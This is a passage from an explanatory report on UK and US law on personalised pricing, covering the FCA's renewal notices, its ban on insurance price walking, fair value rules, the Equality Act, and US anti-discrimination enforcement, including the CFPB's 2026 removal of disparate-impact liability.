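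The most important of these notices concerns insurance renewals. Since April 2017, an insurer offering to renew a home or motor policy has had to show last year's premium next to the new one and remind the customer that they can shop around. Customers who have already renewed four times or more get a stronger reminder. The notice lets customers compare the two prices shortly before they have to decide, but it includes nothing about algorithms or personal data.

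### The trial of renewal letters

The FCA had tested the idea before making it compulsory. In *Encouraging consumers to act at renewal* (2015), Paul Adams and colleagues at the FCA report trials in which insurers randomly assigned different versions of the renewal letter to a total of more than 300,000 home and motor customers. Some versions showed last year's premium, while others used simpler wording or came with a leaflet about shopping around. Because the assignment was random, any difference in what customers did next should come from the letter.

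Showing last year's premium in the renewal letter worked best. It led 11 to 18 per cent more customers to switch insurer or negotiate a lower price, mainly where premiums had risen sharply. Simpler wording and leaflets had little or no effect. The increase is relative, so if 30 of every 100 customers would have switched or negotiated anyway, the new letter would raise that to between 33 and 35. That is a large effect for one extra line, but about two-thirds of customers would still pay whatever the insurer asked.

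This kind of trial also can't show how insurers would respond once every customer received the notice. They might have raised prices less for fear of losing customers, which would have helped even those who never read the letter. Any such effect was too weak to satisfy the FCA. When it studied the market in 2018, after the notices had become compulsory, it still found loyal customers paying much more than new ones, and it later banned price walking.

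The result is encouraging for notices that include a benchmark, but offers much less support for notices that only disclose that a price is personalised. A customer who sees that their premium has risen from £300 to £360 knows how much more they would pay, whereas New York's mandatory disclosure gives no figure.

### How people react to a personalised price

Experiments on personalised pricing itself give mixed results. Priester and colleagues asked people to judge prices in hypothetical shopping situations and found that they thought individual prices less fair. This shows that people object to the practice in principle, but not that they would abandon a purchase, because the participants had nothing to buy and no other shop to visit.

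An OECD laboratory experiment, reported in *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* (2021), came closer to real shopping. Researchers in Ireland and Chile had participants shop on a simulated website and showed some of them a notice that the price was personalised. The notices did little to help people recognise personalised pricing and had no clear effect on what they bought. Some participants probably overlooked the notice among everything else on the page, as shoppers do with cookie banners.

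If that result holds outside the laboratory, it weakens the retailers' warning in the New York case that shoppers will see the notice and abandon their purchases. It also makes it harder for the CMA to prove a misleading omission, which has to be likely to change the average consumer's decision. A company could cite the experiment to argue that customers buy the same things whether or not they know the prices are personalised. The CMA could answer that the experiment tested a poor notice, and that people would behave differently if they saw what others were paying.

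Notices could make some customers worse off. In *Transparency of Behavior-Based Pricing* (2020), Xi Li, Krista Li and Xin Wang model a company that can use a customer's first purchase to set the price of the second. If customers can't see whether the company does this, a company that doesn't plan to may have to keep its first price low to convince them. If every company had to disclose the practice, the absence of a notice would reassure customers, and a company that didn't use it could charge more. In their model, transparency raises profits and leaves consumers worse off. The result depends on customers thinking carefully about how today's purchase will affect tomorrow's price, which is a lot to expect for everyday purchases.

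### When every seller personalises

A notice is most useful if the customer can switch to a shop that charges everybody the same price. If every shop personalises its prices, customers who dislike the practice can't avoid it by switching, and people soon ignore a notice that appears beside every price. Customers can still compare personal quotes, but they have to collect the quotes themselves because they can no longer use what a neighbour paid as a guide to their own price.

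How much customers save by shopping around depends on the sellers. If three grocers buy the same data about a family's children and quote £4.40, £4.42 and £4.45 for milk, searching saves the family at most 5p a carton. But if those prices include a large margin, each grocer has a reason to undercut the others when it believes the family is comparing prices. Competition could then lower the price, but only for families that sellers expect to shop around.

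In the earlier example of a product that costs £60 to supply, a notice that prompts a customer to search might raise their price sensitivity, e, from 3 to 4 and so cut their price from £90 to £80. If a customer ignores the notice, the software may treat that as a sign of lower price sensitivity, reduce its estimate of their e to, say, 2.5, and raise their price to £100. The notice would then help customers who act on it but raise prices for those who don't, who may include people who are ill, short of time or uncomfortable online. A clearer notice would do little for them unless the law also limited how much more a company could charge them.

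## FCA limits on the price itself: renewals and fair value

Since January 2022, the FCA has barred home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than they would pay as new customers. The FCA also requires most retail financial products to offer fair value, which means that the price must be reasonable relative to the benefits the customer gets. This requirement covers far more products than the renewal rule, but it is less precise and much harder to apply.

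### How price walking worked

Price walking means raising a customer's price at successive renewals because they are unlikely to leave. The FCA found that most insurers in its market study did this, and that many kept raising the price after recovering the discount they gave new customers.

The FCA measured the effect by comparing margins, meaning the share of each premium left after expected claims, and allowed for other differences between customers, such as age. Customers who had stayed for more than ten years paid margins about 32 percentage points higher than new customers in home insurance, and about 25 points higher in motor insurance. For example, if an insurer expects a home policy to cost £150 in claims, a new customer charged a 25 per cent margin pays £200. A long-standing customer charged a 57 per cent margin pays about £349 for the same cover and risk.

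The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, meaning at least 50 per cent above the market average for their risk. They would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average. A ban on price walking could never have saved them the whole amount, because nearly half of the motor customers on high margins had been with their insurer for less than four years.

The FCA found no evidence that insurers' overall profits were excessive. Much of what loyal customers overpaid went on discounts for new customers and on the cost of attracting them, which came to £2.3 billion a year across the market. People who switched every year were therefore getting cheap insurance partly at the expense of people who didn't.

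About a third of surveyed customers paying high prices had at least one sign of vulnerability, such as little ability to cope with a financial shock. Among people with combined buildings and contents insurance, those with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes. The FCA did not find that potentially vulnerable motor insurance customers paid higher prices relative to their risk.

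### Why the FCA limited the price

The FCA could have required more disclosure instead of limiting prices. It estimated that its renewal notices saved customers £185 million a year, but they had not ended price walking.

Most people would have learned little from a notice explaining price walking, since about 90 per cent of those surveyed already believed that insurers charged new customers less. The customers who earned insurers the highest margins tended to know least about how the market worked and how good their own deal was, and they were probably the hardest to reach with another notice. Some price comparison websites had tried labelling introductory offers, but few customers remembered the labels or responded to them.

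Competition also works less well when customers don't realise they are paying more. A big enough discount from a rival can win over someone who pays more because they like a brand, but someone who wrongly believes they have a good deal never sees the rival's offer. The FCA found some price differences due to brand preference, but was more worried about those due to lack of awareness.

Even an effective notice would have required more people to spend time and effort searching and switching. Survey respondents valued that time and effort at £38 for home insurance and £42 for motor insurance, or 21 and 13 per cent of the average premium. Insurers would also have had to spend more on winning customers from one another. A limit on renewal prices protects people who stay with their insurer, and it lets others stop switching every year just to avoid a higher renewal price.

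The FCA considered several other measures, including automatically moving customers to cheaper policies and making insurers publish the price differences between their customers. It expected its final package to save consumers £4.2 billion over ten years. According to its *General insurance pricing practices market study*, the FCA had first announced £3.7 billion but corrected the figure after finding an error in its code.

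### The renewal rule, step by step

Under *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing*, a chapter of the FCA's Handbook, an insurer must not set a renewal price higher than the "equivalent new business price". This is the price it would charge the same customer for the same policy if they were new.

Suppose a driver bought a policy through a comparison website three years ago. To calculate the most it can charge for renewal, the insurer must first assume that the driver is coming back through the same website. If the insurer no longer sells through that website, it uses the channel most of its new customers use. Each comparison website counts as a separate channel, as does each chain of brokers.

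The insurer then works out what it would charge the driver today as a new customer. It must account for anything it has learned about the driver's risk during the policy, whether that raises or lowers the price. For example, a telematics device, which records how somebody drives, might show that the driver brakes gently and rarely drives at night. Suppose the resulting price is £400.

Next, the insurer must subtract any cash incentive the driver would get as a new customer. If it gives £40 cashback to new customers from that website, the equivalent new business price is £360, and the insurer can't quote more than that in the renewal notice. An insurer that charged everyone £400 but gave the cashback only to new customers would be overcharging this driver by £40. The driver will still pay £30 more than last year, which is lawful because last year's price isn't used in the calculation.

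Retail vouchers, loyalty points, a free month and a free add-on all count as cash or its equivalent, but toys, carbon offsetting and a chance to win back the premium do not. The last exclusion is slightly odd. A one-in-ten chance of recovering a £400 premium is worth £40 on average, the same as £40 cashback, yet the insurer can offer it to new customers without reducing anybody's renewal price. The FCA based the distinction on an online experiment, described in its policy statement on the rules, *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021). Participants found it harder to work out a policy's long-term cost when it came with a cash-like incentive.

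A voucher that the website hands out counts if the insurer funds any of it, but not if the website pays for it all and has no part in setting renewal prices.

The limit applies on the day the insurer prepares the renewal notice, which is often a month or more before the policy ends. If the insurer cuts its prices for new customers in the meantime, the driver may find a cheaper quote from the same company even though it has not broken the rule. The FCA suggested that insurers might mention this in the renewal letter. It also kept the requirement to remind long-standing customers to shop around, since another insurer may still be cheaper.

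### What insurers may still do

The FCA's renewal rule bars an insurer from charging a customer more to renew than it would charge the same person as a new customer. The comparison is not with other customers, so an insurer can still earn a larger margin on a driver it thinks is unlikely to shop around, as long as it would charge that driver the same price as a new customer.

The renewal rule also allows prices to differ between channels. A customer who first bought by phone may pay more at renewal than one who bought online, if new customers face the same difference. Older people who are uncomfortable buying insurance online could therefore pay more.

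Insurers may charge existing customers less than new ones for any reason, including loyalty. An insurer can therefore phase in a price increase for existing customers, but not a price cut. If its price for a new customer rises from £400 to £460, it can raise the renewal price over several years. If the new-customer price falls to £340, it can charge no more than £340 at the next renewal.

The renewal pricing rules cover only home and motor policies sold to consumers, and related extras such as breakdown cover and monthly payment plans. Pet and travel insurers can still raise their prices at each renewal, subject to the fair value rules.

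The FCA tried to anticipate ways round the ban. An insurer must not use a pricing model that systematically raises prices the longer a customer has stayed, even if the model doesn't use that length of time directly. It also must not close a cheaper sales channel to charge the prices of a more expensive one, or move customers to a new company mainly to charge them more.

A separate rule covers old products that attract few new customers. Without it, an insurer could set a price for new buyers so high that nobody would pay it, then charge existing customers the same. The insurer must compare existing customers' renewal price with the price of a similar product it actively sells, adjusting fairly for differences in cover. If it has no similar product, it still can't discriminate against customers based on how long they have stayed.

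### How well the ban has worked

In July 2025 the FCA published its own assessment of the reforms, *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). The FCA's economists collected data from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering about a tenth of each firm's customers from the start of 2019 to March 2024. These firms had about 80 per cent of the home market and 57 per cent of the motor market.

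Average prices changed as follows, without any adjustment for inflation:

| | 2019–2021 | 2022–March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the gap between what existing and new customers paid fell from about £95 to £49. It narrowed because new customers paid more. Existing customers paid almost exactly the same as before, which was a cut in real terms after several years of high inflation.

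The motor figures are harder to interpret because the price gap widened and the FCA counts this as a success. Existing motor customers are much safer to insure on average than new ones, so they should have been paying a good deal less. They paid only £21 less than new customers before the ban, and £109 less afterwards. Margins are easier to interpret than prices here. They used to rise steeply with the number of years a customer had stayed, but now rise much more gently in both markets.

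Chan and colleagues report that some insurers' margins still rose with length of stay, and that when supervisors investigated these insurers, most had a valid explanation. People who care little about price tend to choose a more expensive policy and then keep it. If an insurer earns more from these customers from the outset, its average margin will rise with length of stay because they make up a growing share of those who remain, even if it charges nobody more for renewing. This is lawful, but it means that insurers can still earn more from people who don't compare prices.

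#### Did customers pay less overall?

A simple comparison of prices before and after 2022 can't show whether the ban saved customers money, because the cost of claims rose sharply at the same time. The FCA's *Roadmap for retail insurance* (2025) reports that motor claims costs rose by 34 per cent between 2019 and 2023 at the 12 insurers it examined. The economists also couldn't compare insurers under the ban with insurers outside it, because it applied to all of them.

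The economists divided policies into groups by insurer, sales channel and type of cover, and measured how quickly, before the ban, margins had risen with each year a customer stayed. They then compared how average prices changed in groups with a lot of price walking and groups with little. Prices in the two kinds of group had followed similar trends before 2022, so the economists attributed later differences to the reforms.

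On this estimate, the reforms cut the average motor premium by £6.63, or a little over 1 per cent. Across 27.9 million policies, that saves customers £185 million a year, or about £1.6 billion over ten years. The range for the ten-year figure is very wide, from £163 million to £3 billion. The FCA had predicted ten-year savings of £2.5 billion for motor insurance and £1.7 billion for home insurance, but the economists found no statistically significant effect on average home insurance prices.

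Because the method compares insurers with one another, it may miss changes that spread to all of them. An insurer that had never walked its prices still competed with those that had, and it may have raised its own prices for new customers when these rivals withdrew their cheapest offers. The true saving could then be smaller than the estimate. It could also be larger, if such insurers cut their prices instead.

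The evaluation also can't show who gained, except that loyal customers benefited at the expense of people who used to switch every year. Either group may include both rich and poor people. The FCA had expected the change to favour older people. In motor insurance, customers under 45 had stayed with their insurer for less than two years on average, and those aged 65 or over for more than four. Several respondents to the FCA's consultation had warned that young drivers and people on low incomes would lose their discounts. The FCA replied that the discounted prices had been unsustainably low and that regular switchers did not always get them.

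#### Side effects

The evidence is mixed on whether insurers made up for lost revenue by offering worse cover. Average claims payments stayed stable and home insurance limits mostly rose, but motor customers had to pay more of each claim themselves. Chan and colleagues found no sign that insurers had stripped features from their standard policies. However, the comparison site Go.Compare reported that the number of basic "essentials" car policies had almost tripled, and a quarter of the firms in the FCA's sample didn't sell them.

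Insurers may be using some of these new products and brands to avoid the ban. Suppose an insurer launches a brand that costs a typical driver £300 and attracts many customers. Two years later it raises the brand's price to £380 for everybody. Few new customers will choose the brand, but plenty of existing ones will renew. The insurer has complied with the rule because a new customer would also pay £380. It can then launch another brand at £300. The FCA calls this brand cycling. An insurer can do something similar by renaming its existing policy "Gold" and selling new customers a cheaper "Bronze".

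The FCA says it has to judge such strategies case by case, since a company may have good reasons to run several brands or sell a basic policy. The rule's most serious weakness is probably that it ties the renewal price to the price for new customers, which restrains the insurer only while it still wants new customers for that product.

The share of customers leaving their insurer changed less than might have been expected. Between 2020 and 2022, it fell from 26 to 25 per cent for home insurance and rose from 39 to 40 per cent for motor insurance. But long-standing customers became less likely to leave and recent ones more likely, as the FCA had hoped.

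### What fair value requires

The fair value rules apply to products that the renewal rule doesn't cover, and to prices that comply with it. Insurers follow PROD 4, the part of the Handbook on how firms design and review their products. Most other retail financial firms follow similar rules on price and value in the Consumer Duty.

An insurer has to assess value before it sells a product and regularly afterwards. It first defines the customers the product is for, then compares what they get, including the quality of the cover and service, with the total price they are likely to pay, including extras and finance. It also has to examine how much of the premium each broker or other seller takes and what they do to earn it. The insurer must consider future renewals too, so it can't justify a product by its first-year price alone.

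There is no formula for deciding whether a product offers fair value. One useful indicator is the share of premiums paid out in claims, which in 2023 was 56 per cent for motor insurance and 45 per cent for combined home insurance. A low figure needs explaining, but it does not prove that a product is poor value, since the policy may cover rare disasters or claims may have been unusually low that year.

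Neither set of rules requires a firm to charge everybody the same. Under the FCA's guidance on the Consumer Duty, a firm may charge different groups different prices if each group gets fair value and the firm gives particular attention to customers who may be vulnerable. A firm can easily defend a price difference that reflects a difference in cost. An introductory discount can also be acceptable if those who pay the full price still get a reasonable deal.

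The FCA says insurers should check whether long-standing home and motor customers get worse service than newer ones, and whether a smaller share of their premiums goes on claims. Suppose each group receives an average of £120 a year in claims, but newer customers pay £200 in premiums and long-standing ones pay £300. Claims would account for 60 per cent of newer customers' premiums and 40 per cent of long-standing customers' premiums, and the insurer would have to explain the difference.

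The FCA also says that an insurer breaks the fair value rules if it raises the price of the insurance itself because a customer pays by instalments, unless it has an objective and reasonable basis for doing so. Evidence that these customers make more claims might provide that basis, but evidence that they have fewer alternatives would not.

These tests are less effective against finely personalised prices. Firms assess value by group, and largely choose the groups themselves. A firm that compares age bands may find that each gets fair value on average, and overlook the people within each band who pay a high margin because they never shop around. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises insurers to check their approaches to risk and to margin separately, because the fair value rules may affect each differently. Separate checks would at least stop an insurer from using an accurate forecast of claims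 to hide a high margin.

In August 2024 the FCA published a review of how insurers and brokers were applying PROD 4. Many insurers could not show that their products offered fair value. Their assessments were often too general and relied on poor data about what customers received. Some described their intended customers so broadly that it was hard to judge whether the product suited them. Brokers often failed to justify their commission by the work they did or the benefit to the customer. Firms that found a problem were sometimes slow to act.

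### How the FCA enforces its rules

The FCA's enforcement powers go well beyond the FTC's under Section 5. The FCA can fine a firm for a first breach without going to court, and the law sets no maximum. It can also restrict or withdraw a firm's permission to do business, ban individuals from working in the industry, and order firms to compensate customers. A firm can challenge these decisions before a tribunal.

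The FCA has mostly dealt with price walking through supervision. It required a senior manager at each insurer to confirm every year that the firm was complying, and collected data on what customers paid, broken down by how long they had been with the insurer. Chan and colleagues report that most breaches came from technical errors, such as a system that failed to update the price when a customer's details changed. A few firms had misunderstood the rules. The supervisors found no evidence that anyone had broken them deliberately, and firms compensated the customers they had overcharged. In 2023 the insurer Direct Line said it expected to repay about £30 million to customers whose renewal prices it had miscalculated.

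#### Guaranteed asset protection insurance

The FCA went further with guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance. If a car is stolen or written off, an ordinary motor policy pays only what the car was worth at the time. GAP insurance covers the difference between that amount and what the owner paid for the car or still owes on a loan. Car dealers often sell it with the car.

FCA data showed that only 6 per cent of GAP premiums went on claims, and that some insurers paid up to 70 per cent of the premium in commission to dealers and others in the sales chain. The FCA asked insurers to prove that customers were getting fair value, and in February 2024 insurers with about 80 per cent of the market agreed to stop selling GAP insurance. Some resumed sales later that year with changed terms.

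The case had little to do with personal data, but it shows how much pressure the FCA can apply through the fair value rules. The FCA left the insurers to show that their price was reasonable, and most stopped selling while they tried, even though it had not set a price or formally banned anything. An insurer could face the same demand if its personalised margins mean that one group gets very little for its money.

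#### Paying by the month

Premium finance, which lets customers pay for insurance in monthly instalments, was a less clear-cut case. About 40 per cent of home and motor policyholders use it. Some choose it for convenience, but many can't afford to pay for a year at once. The FCA reported in 2025 that firms which charged for it typically set an annual percentage rate of 20 to 30 per cent. Almost a fifth of users paid more than 30 per cent. Among customers who paid monthly, more than a third of those with home insurance were charged no interest, compared with fewer than one in twenty of those with motor insurance.

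The renewal rule also stops a firm from charging a higher APR on these loans at renewal than it would charge a new customer, but it doesn't prevent a rate that is high for everybody. Lending by instalments costs firms money because some customers stop paying, but the FCA found that some firms earned much more from it than it cost them. The FCA said in a press release, *Premium hikes driven by claims costs* (2025), that it would first try to deal with any problems through the Consumer Duty.

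By the time the FCA published its final report in February 2026, average APRs had fallen by 4.1 percentage points, and it decided not to impose a cap. On a £600 premium repaid over 12 months, a fall from 25 to 20.9 per cent would reduce the interest from about £76 to £64. The saving is modest, but it went to people who often had no other way to pay, and firms cut their rates without a new rule. A cap would have protected customers on the highest rates more reliably, since an average can fall while some still pay over 30 per cent. But it might have led firms to refuse instalments to customers who seemed likely to default.

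### Insurers' objections

Insurers mostly accepted that the FCA had to act on price walking, but many objected to the timetable and the cost. The FCA had proposed four months to prepare, and most firms said they needed at least a year to change their pricing models and computer systems. The FCA gave them about seven months for the pricing rules. It also let them finish preparing as late as 17 January 2022, if they compensated any customers who lost money because they had been quoted too high a price since the start of the year. It refused to wait longer because customers were losing money in the meantime.

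Small insurers reported spending more than the FCA had forecast. The initial changes cost them an average of £5 million each, against a forecast of £2.2 million, and they spent £0.8 million a year after that, against £0.3 million. Large firms reported spending less than forecast at first (£6.3 million instead of £9.4 million) but more each year after that (£1.2 million instead of £0.7 million). Only 11 firms gave figures, and those with high costs may have been the most likely to reply.

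If 100 firms each spent £1.2 million a year on compliance, the total would be £120 million, less than the central estimate of £185 million a year in savings for motor customers. But the savings are a transfer from insurers to customers, while compliance spending is a cost to the economy. At the bottom of the estimated range, motor customers save only £19 million a year, and insurers could easily be spending more than that on compliance.

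The FCA has since started to reduce reporting requirements. In June 2025 it began consulting on abolishing the return in which senior managers confirm compliance, and in 2026 it set out plans to cut the pricing data returns. This would save money, but supervisors have used that data to find insurers whose margins rise the longer a customer stays. With less data, the FCA would depend more on complaints, and customers who don't know what a new customer would pay have little reason to complain.

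A more lasting objection is that the rules are vague, especially those on fair value. Mondaq's legal commentary *FCA's new rules on general insurance pricing practices* (2021) calls the fair value rules "onerous and opaque" and more troublesome than the ban on price walking. Intelligent Insurer's *Uncertainty remains following FCA pricing review* (2021) reports similar concerns about uncertainty from the consultancy Willis Towers Watson.

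The FCA has defended the vagueness of its rules by arguing that more detail would stop insurers from pricing accurately. Some firms wanted a list of the risk factors they could use, but the FCA said this would restrict their freedom to price according to risk. Others asked what to do about long-standing customers for whom they lacked information that they now request from new customers. The FCA considered making insurers assume either an average answer or the one most favourable to the customer. Firms that commented generally opposed both ideas, so the FCA let each insurer choose its own method.

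Insurers must keep written records of how they resolved any "areas of discretion, ambiguity or potential uncertainty" in the renewal rules, and give them to the FCA if it asks. An insurer that has made a reasonable choice and recorded its reasons is in a much stronger position than one that tries to reconstruct them after a complaint. The FCA may still disagree with the choice, and that uncertainty may cost a small insurer more than a strict rule would.

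## What counts as discrimination in a price

Economists and lawyers mean different things by discrimination. Economists say a company discriminates whenever it charges two people different prices for reasons other than cost. Examples include charging shoppers £80 and £90 for the same £60 product, or giving students a discount at the cinema. In the legal sense, a company discriminates if it treats somebody worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. In some cases, it also discriminates if a neutral pricing rule puts people with one of those characteristics at a greater disadvantage without good reason. Most price discrimination in the economist's sense is lawful, because being in a hurry or disliking comparison websites is not a protected characteristic.

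### Direct discrimination in Britain

Section 29 of the Equality Act 2010 prohibits businesses in Great Britain that serve the public from discriminating in the terms on which they provide a service. Price is one of those terms. The government's notes on the Act say that services include goods and facilities, so the section applies to supermarkets as well as insurers. For prices, the protected characteristics are age (for adults), disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Marriage is protected at work but not in the sale of services, so a motor insurer may charge single drivers more than married ones.

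Direct discrimination means treating somebody less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A company cannot defend it by showing that the price was accurate, profitable or well meant. In 1985 Eastleigh council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James had to pay 75p while his wife got in free, although both were 61. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but in 1990 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that it had discriminated directly against men.

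A pricing system can therefore discriminate directly without a field marked "sex" if it uses a criterion that separates people in the same way. The Act also protects people whom a company wrongly believes to have a protected characteristic. If software infers from a shopper's name and purchases that she is Muslim, and raises her price for that reason, she is protected even if she is Christian.

Age is the exception, since section 13 of the Act allows a company to treat people differently because of their age if it can show that this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Another provision allows concessions for particular age groups, so a cinema does not have to justify cheap tickets for pensioners.

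### Indirect discrimination and how a company can justify it

Few companies set prices by race or religion on purpose. The more likely problem is a rule that applies to everybody but costs one group more, which section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 covers as indirect discrimination. A customer has to show that the rule puts people who share their characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and that they suffer that disadvantage themselves. The company then has to show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

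The customer does not have to explain why the rule has this effect. The Supreme Court decided this in 2017 in *Essop v Home Office*, a case about a civil service test that older and minority ethnic candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. This helps customers who challenge an algorithm, because they may be able to show a gap in prices without knowing which inputs caused it.

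A grocer might charge households with several children £4.40 for milk instead of £4.00. Number of children is not a protected characteristic, but if large families are more common in one ethnic or religious group, the surcharge puts that group at a disadvantage, and the grocer has to justify it. A court would ask whether the grocer had a legitimate aim, whether the surcharge helped to achieve it, whether a less harmful rule would have worked as well, and whether the benefit outweighed the harm to the group.

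If large orders cost more to deliver, recovering that cost is probably a legitimate aim, though a delivery fee based on weight would achieve it better. Earning more from parents because they have little time to shop around is much harder to defend. In employment cases, courts have held that an employer can't justify indirect discrimination solely by its wish to save money, although its need to live within its means can count towards a justification. A judge might well apply the same reasoning to a company that only wanted a higher margin, but British courts do not seem to have ruled on this for personalised prices.

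The same reasoning applies differently to the two parts of an insurance premium. An insurer can usually justify the part that covers expected claims, because it would lose money if it ignored differences in risk. It can't justify a higher margin in this way if the margin is higher only because the customer seems unlikely to leave.

### Exceptions for insurers and lenders

Schedule 3 to the Act gives financial firms special exceptions, the widest of which is for age. The Act lets a bank or insurer treat people differently because of their age when it provides a financial service, but any use of age in assessing a customer's risk must rest on relevant information from a source the firm can reasonably trust. An insurer with good accident statistics can therefore charge a 19-year-old several times as much as a 45-year-old.

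As drafted, the condition applies only to the assessment of risk. An insurer that assessed risk properly and then charged older customers a higher margin because they tend to stay could apparently still rely on the exception. The FCA found insurers using age in this way, and its rules on renewals and fair value probably restrain the practice more than the Equality Act does.

The exception for disability is narrower. An insurer may charge a disabled person more only if it relies on information that is relevant to the risk and comes from a reliable source, and only if the higher charge is reasonable. A travel insurer could use medical data to charge somebody with a heart condition more. It could not use this exception to charge a disabled customer a higher margin because they find it hard to shop around, as that difficulty has nothing to do with the risk.

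There is no equivalent exception for race, religion or sexual orientation. An insurer could not use ethnicity to set a premium even if it had perfect data showing that one ethnic group made more claims.

Insurers were once allowed to charge men and women different prices. Women had fewer and cheaper accidents, so insurers charged them less for motor cover, and some brands were aimed at women. The European directive on the subject was meant to make premiums equal for men and women, but it let countries allow differences based on accurate statistics. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged this exemption, and in March 2011 the European Court of Justice declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. The court found that because the exemption had no time limit, it could have defeated the directive's aim indefinitely.

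The UK removed its exception for sex from the Equality Act on the same day. Willans' *Equality Act 2010 update* (2012), a law firm's note from that month, warned that insurers would have to reconsider products offering women better terms. Brexit did not reverse this, because the ban now comes from the British statute itself. Insurers could charge men and women different premiums again only if that law changed. Policies from before the deadline kept their old terms. Insurers may still charge more for a powerful car or a speeding conviction, even if more men have them, provided they can justify the effect.

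### Who enforces the Equality Act

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Act. Under the *Equality Act 2006*, it can investigate whether a company has broken the law and, if so, serve it with an unlawful act notice. Customers can also sue in the county court, or the sheriff court in Scotland, but few people would sue over an extra 40p on a carton of milk. If indirect discrimination was unintentional, the county court must also consider other remedies before it awards damages.

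The FCA has no power to enforce the Act, as it told someone in 2025 who had complained about a financial firm (Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner, 2025). But the FCA's 2021 *Memorandum of Understanding* with the EHRC notes that a breach of the Act is likely to breach the FCA's own rules as well. The FCA can then act under those rules, without bringing a discrimination claim.

The Consumer Duty lets the FCA act before a customer sues. Under the FCA's *Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty*, a firm should investigate why customers who share a protected characteristic get different outcomes from other customers, and satisfy itself that the difference is compatible with both the Duty and the Equality Act. The FCA therefore expects firms to look for evidence of disadvantage that customers would otherwise have to find themselves to sue. A firm that can explain a difference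 need not change its prices, because the guidance does not treat every difference as a breach.

### Federal law in the United States

American lawyers call intentional discrimination disparate treatment. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a business can be liable for the unequal effects of a neutral practice without proof of intent. The two resemble the British concepts of direct and indirect discrimination, but those apply to almost everything a business sells, while disparate impact applies only under certain American statutes.

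The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. It applies to every part of a credit transaction, including the interest rate. A car dealer can break ECOA by charging Black customers more for a loan, but a different law covers discrimination in the price of the car itself.

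That law is usually Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. It covers ordinary purchases, but the customer has to prove intentional discrimination. In 2020 the Supreme Court added that a claimant must show they would have been treated better had they been of another race. Evidence only that an algorithm charges Black shoppers more on average would fall well short of this.

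Title II of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, but it does not cover most shops or discrimination by sex. The Americans with Disabilities Act bans disability discrimination in shops and most other businesses open to the public. The Fair Housing Act applies to rents and mortgages, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows claims based on disparate impact.

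The United States has no general federal law that stops a shop from charging women more than men, or older customers more than younger ones, for the same product. It also has no general federal law against neutral pricing rules that happen to charge Black customers more. In most states, a grocer's algorithm can therefore set prices that a British grocer would have to justify.

### The FTC's cases against car dealers

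The FTC shares responsibility for enforcing ECOA against car dealers, and between 2022 and 2024 it brought several cases about the prices they charged for loans and add-ons. When a dealer arranges a loan, the lender quotes an interest rate based on the buyer's credit. The dealer can then add a markup and keep some or all of the extra interest. The markup resembles the individual margin in a British insurance premium because it is added to a price that already reflects risk, in this case the risk of default.

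| Dealer | Alleged average gap, compared with non-Latino white customers | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Napleton (April 2022, with Illinois) | Black customers paid about $190 more in interest and $99 more for similar add-ons | $10 million |
| Passport (October 2022) | Black customers paid about $291 more, and Latino customers about $235 more, in financing costs | About $3.4 million |
| Coulter (August 2024, with Arizona) | Latino customers paid nearly $1,200 more in interest and add-ons | $2.6 million |

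The FTC used statistics to compare what customers from different groups had paid, and traced the gaps to the freedom dealers gave their staff to set markups and sell extras. It did not need a salesperson to admit that race had influenced a price. Lenders generally may not ask for a car buyer's race, so investigators usually have to estimate it, typically from surnames and addresses.

In the Passport case, the FTC also alleged that discrimination was itself an unfair practice under Section 5. If a court accepted that theory, the agency could use it against a grocer as well as a lender, since Section 5 is not limited to credit. But all three dealers settled, so no judge ruled on the theory or tested the statistics. The settlement amounts do not show how much harm the discrimination did, because the settlements also covered claims that the dealers had charged customers for extras without their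 agreement.

Salespeople, not algorithms, set these prices. Software would apply the same rule to every customer, which could remove the favouritism that comes from leaving markups to staff. But it could also learn from past sales that some customers accept higher markups, and then charge people like them more.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include disparate-impact liability (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). An executive order can stop agencies from bringing cases, though it can't repeal a statute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under ECOA, had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement before it changed those rules, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

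On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a revision of those rules, known as Regulation B, that removed what it called the "effects test". The CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had never taken this position before. The CFPB adopted the revision, effective 21 July, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments on its proposal opposed it.

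The CFPB bases its position on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) summarises the agency's view that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. The CFPB also relies on Supreme Court decisions, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). The court allowed claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act partly because that act refers to the results of an action, and ECOA has no similar wording.

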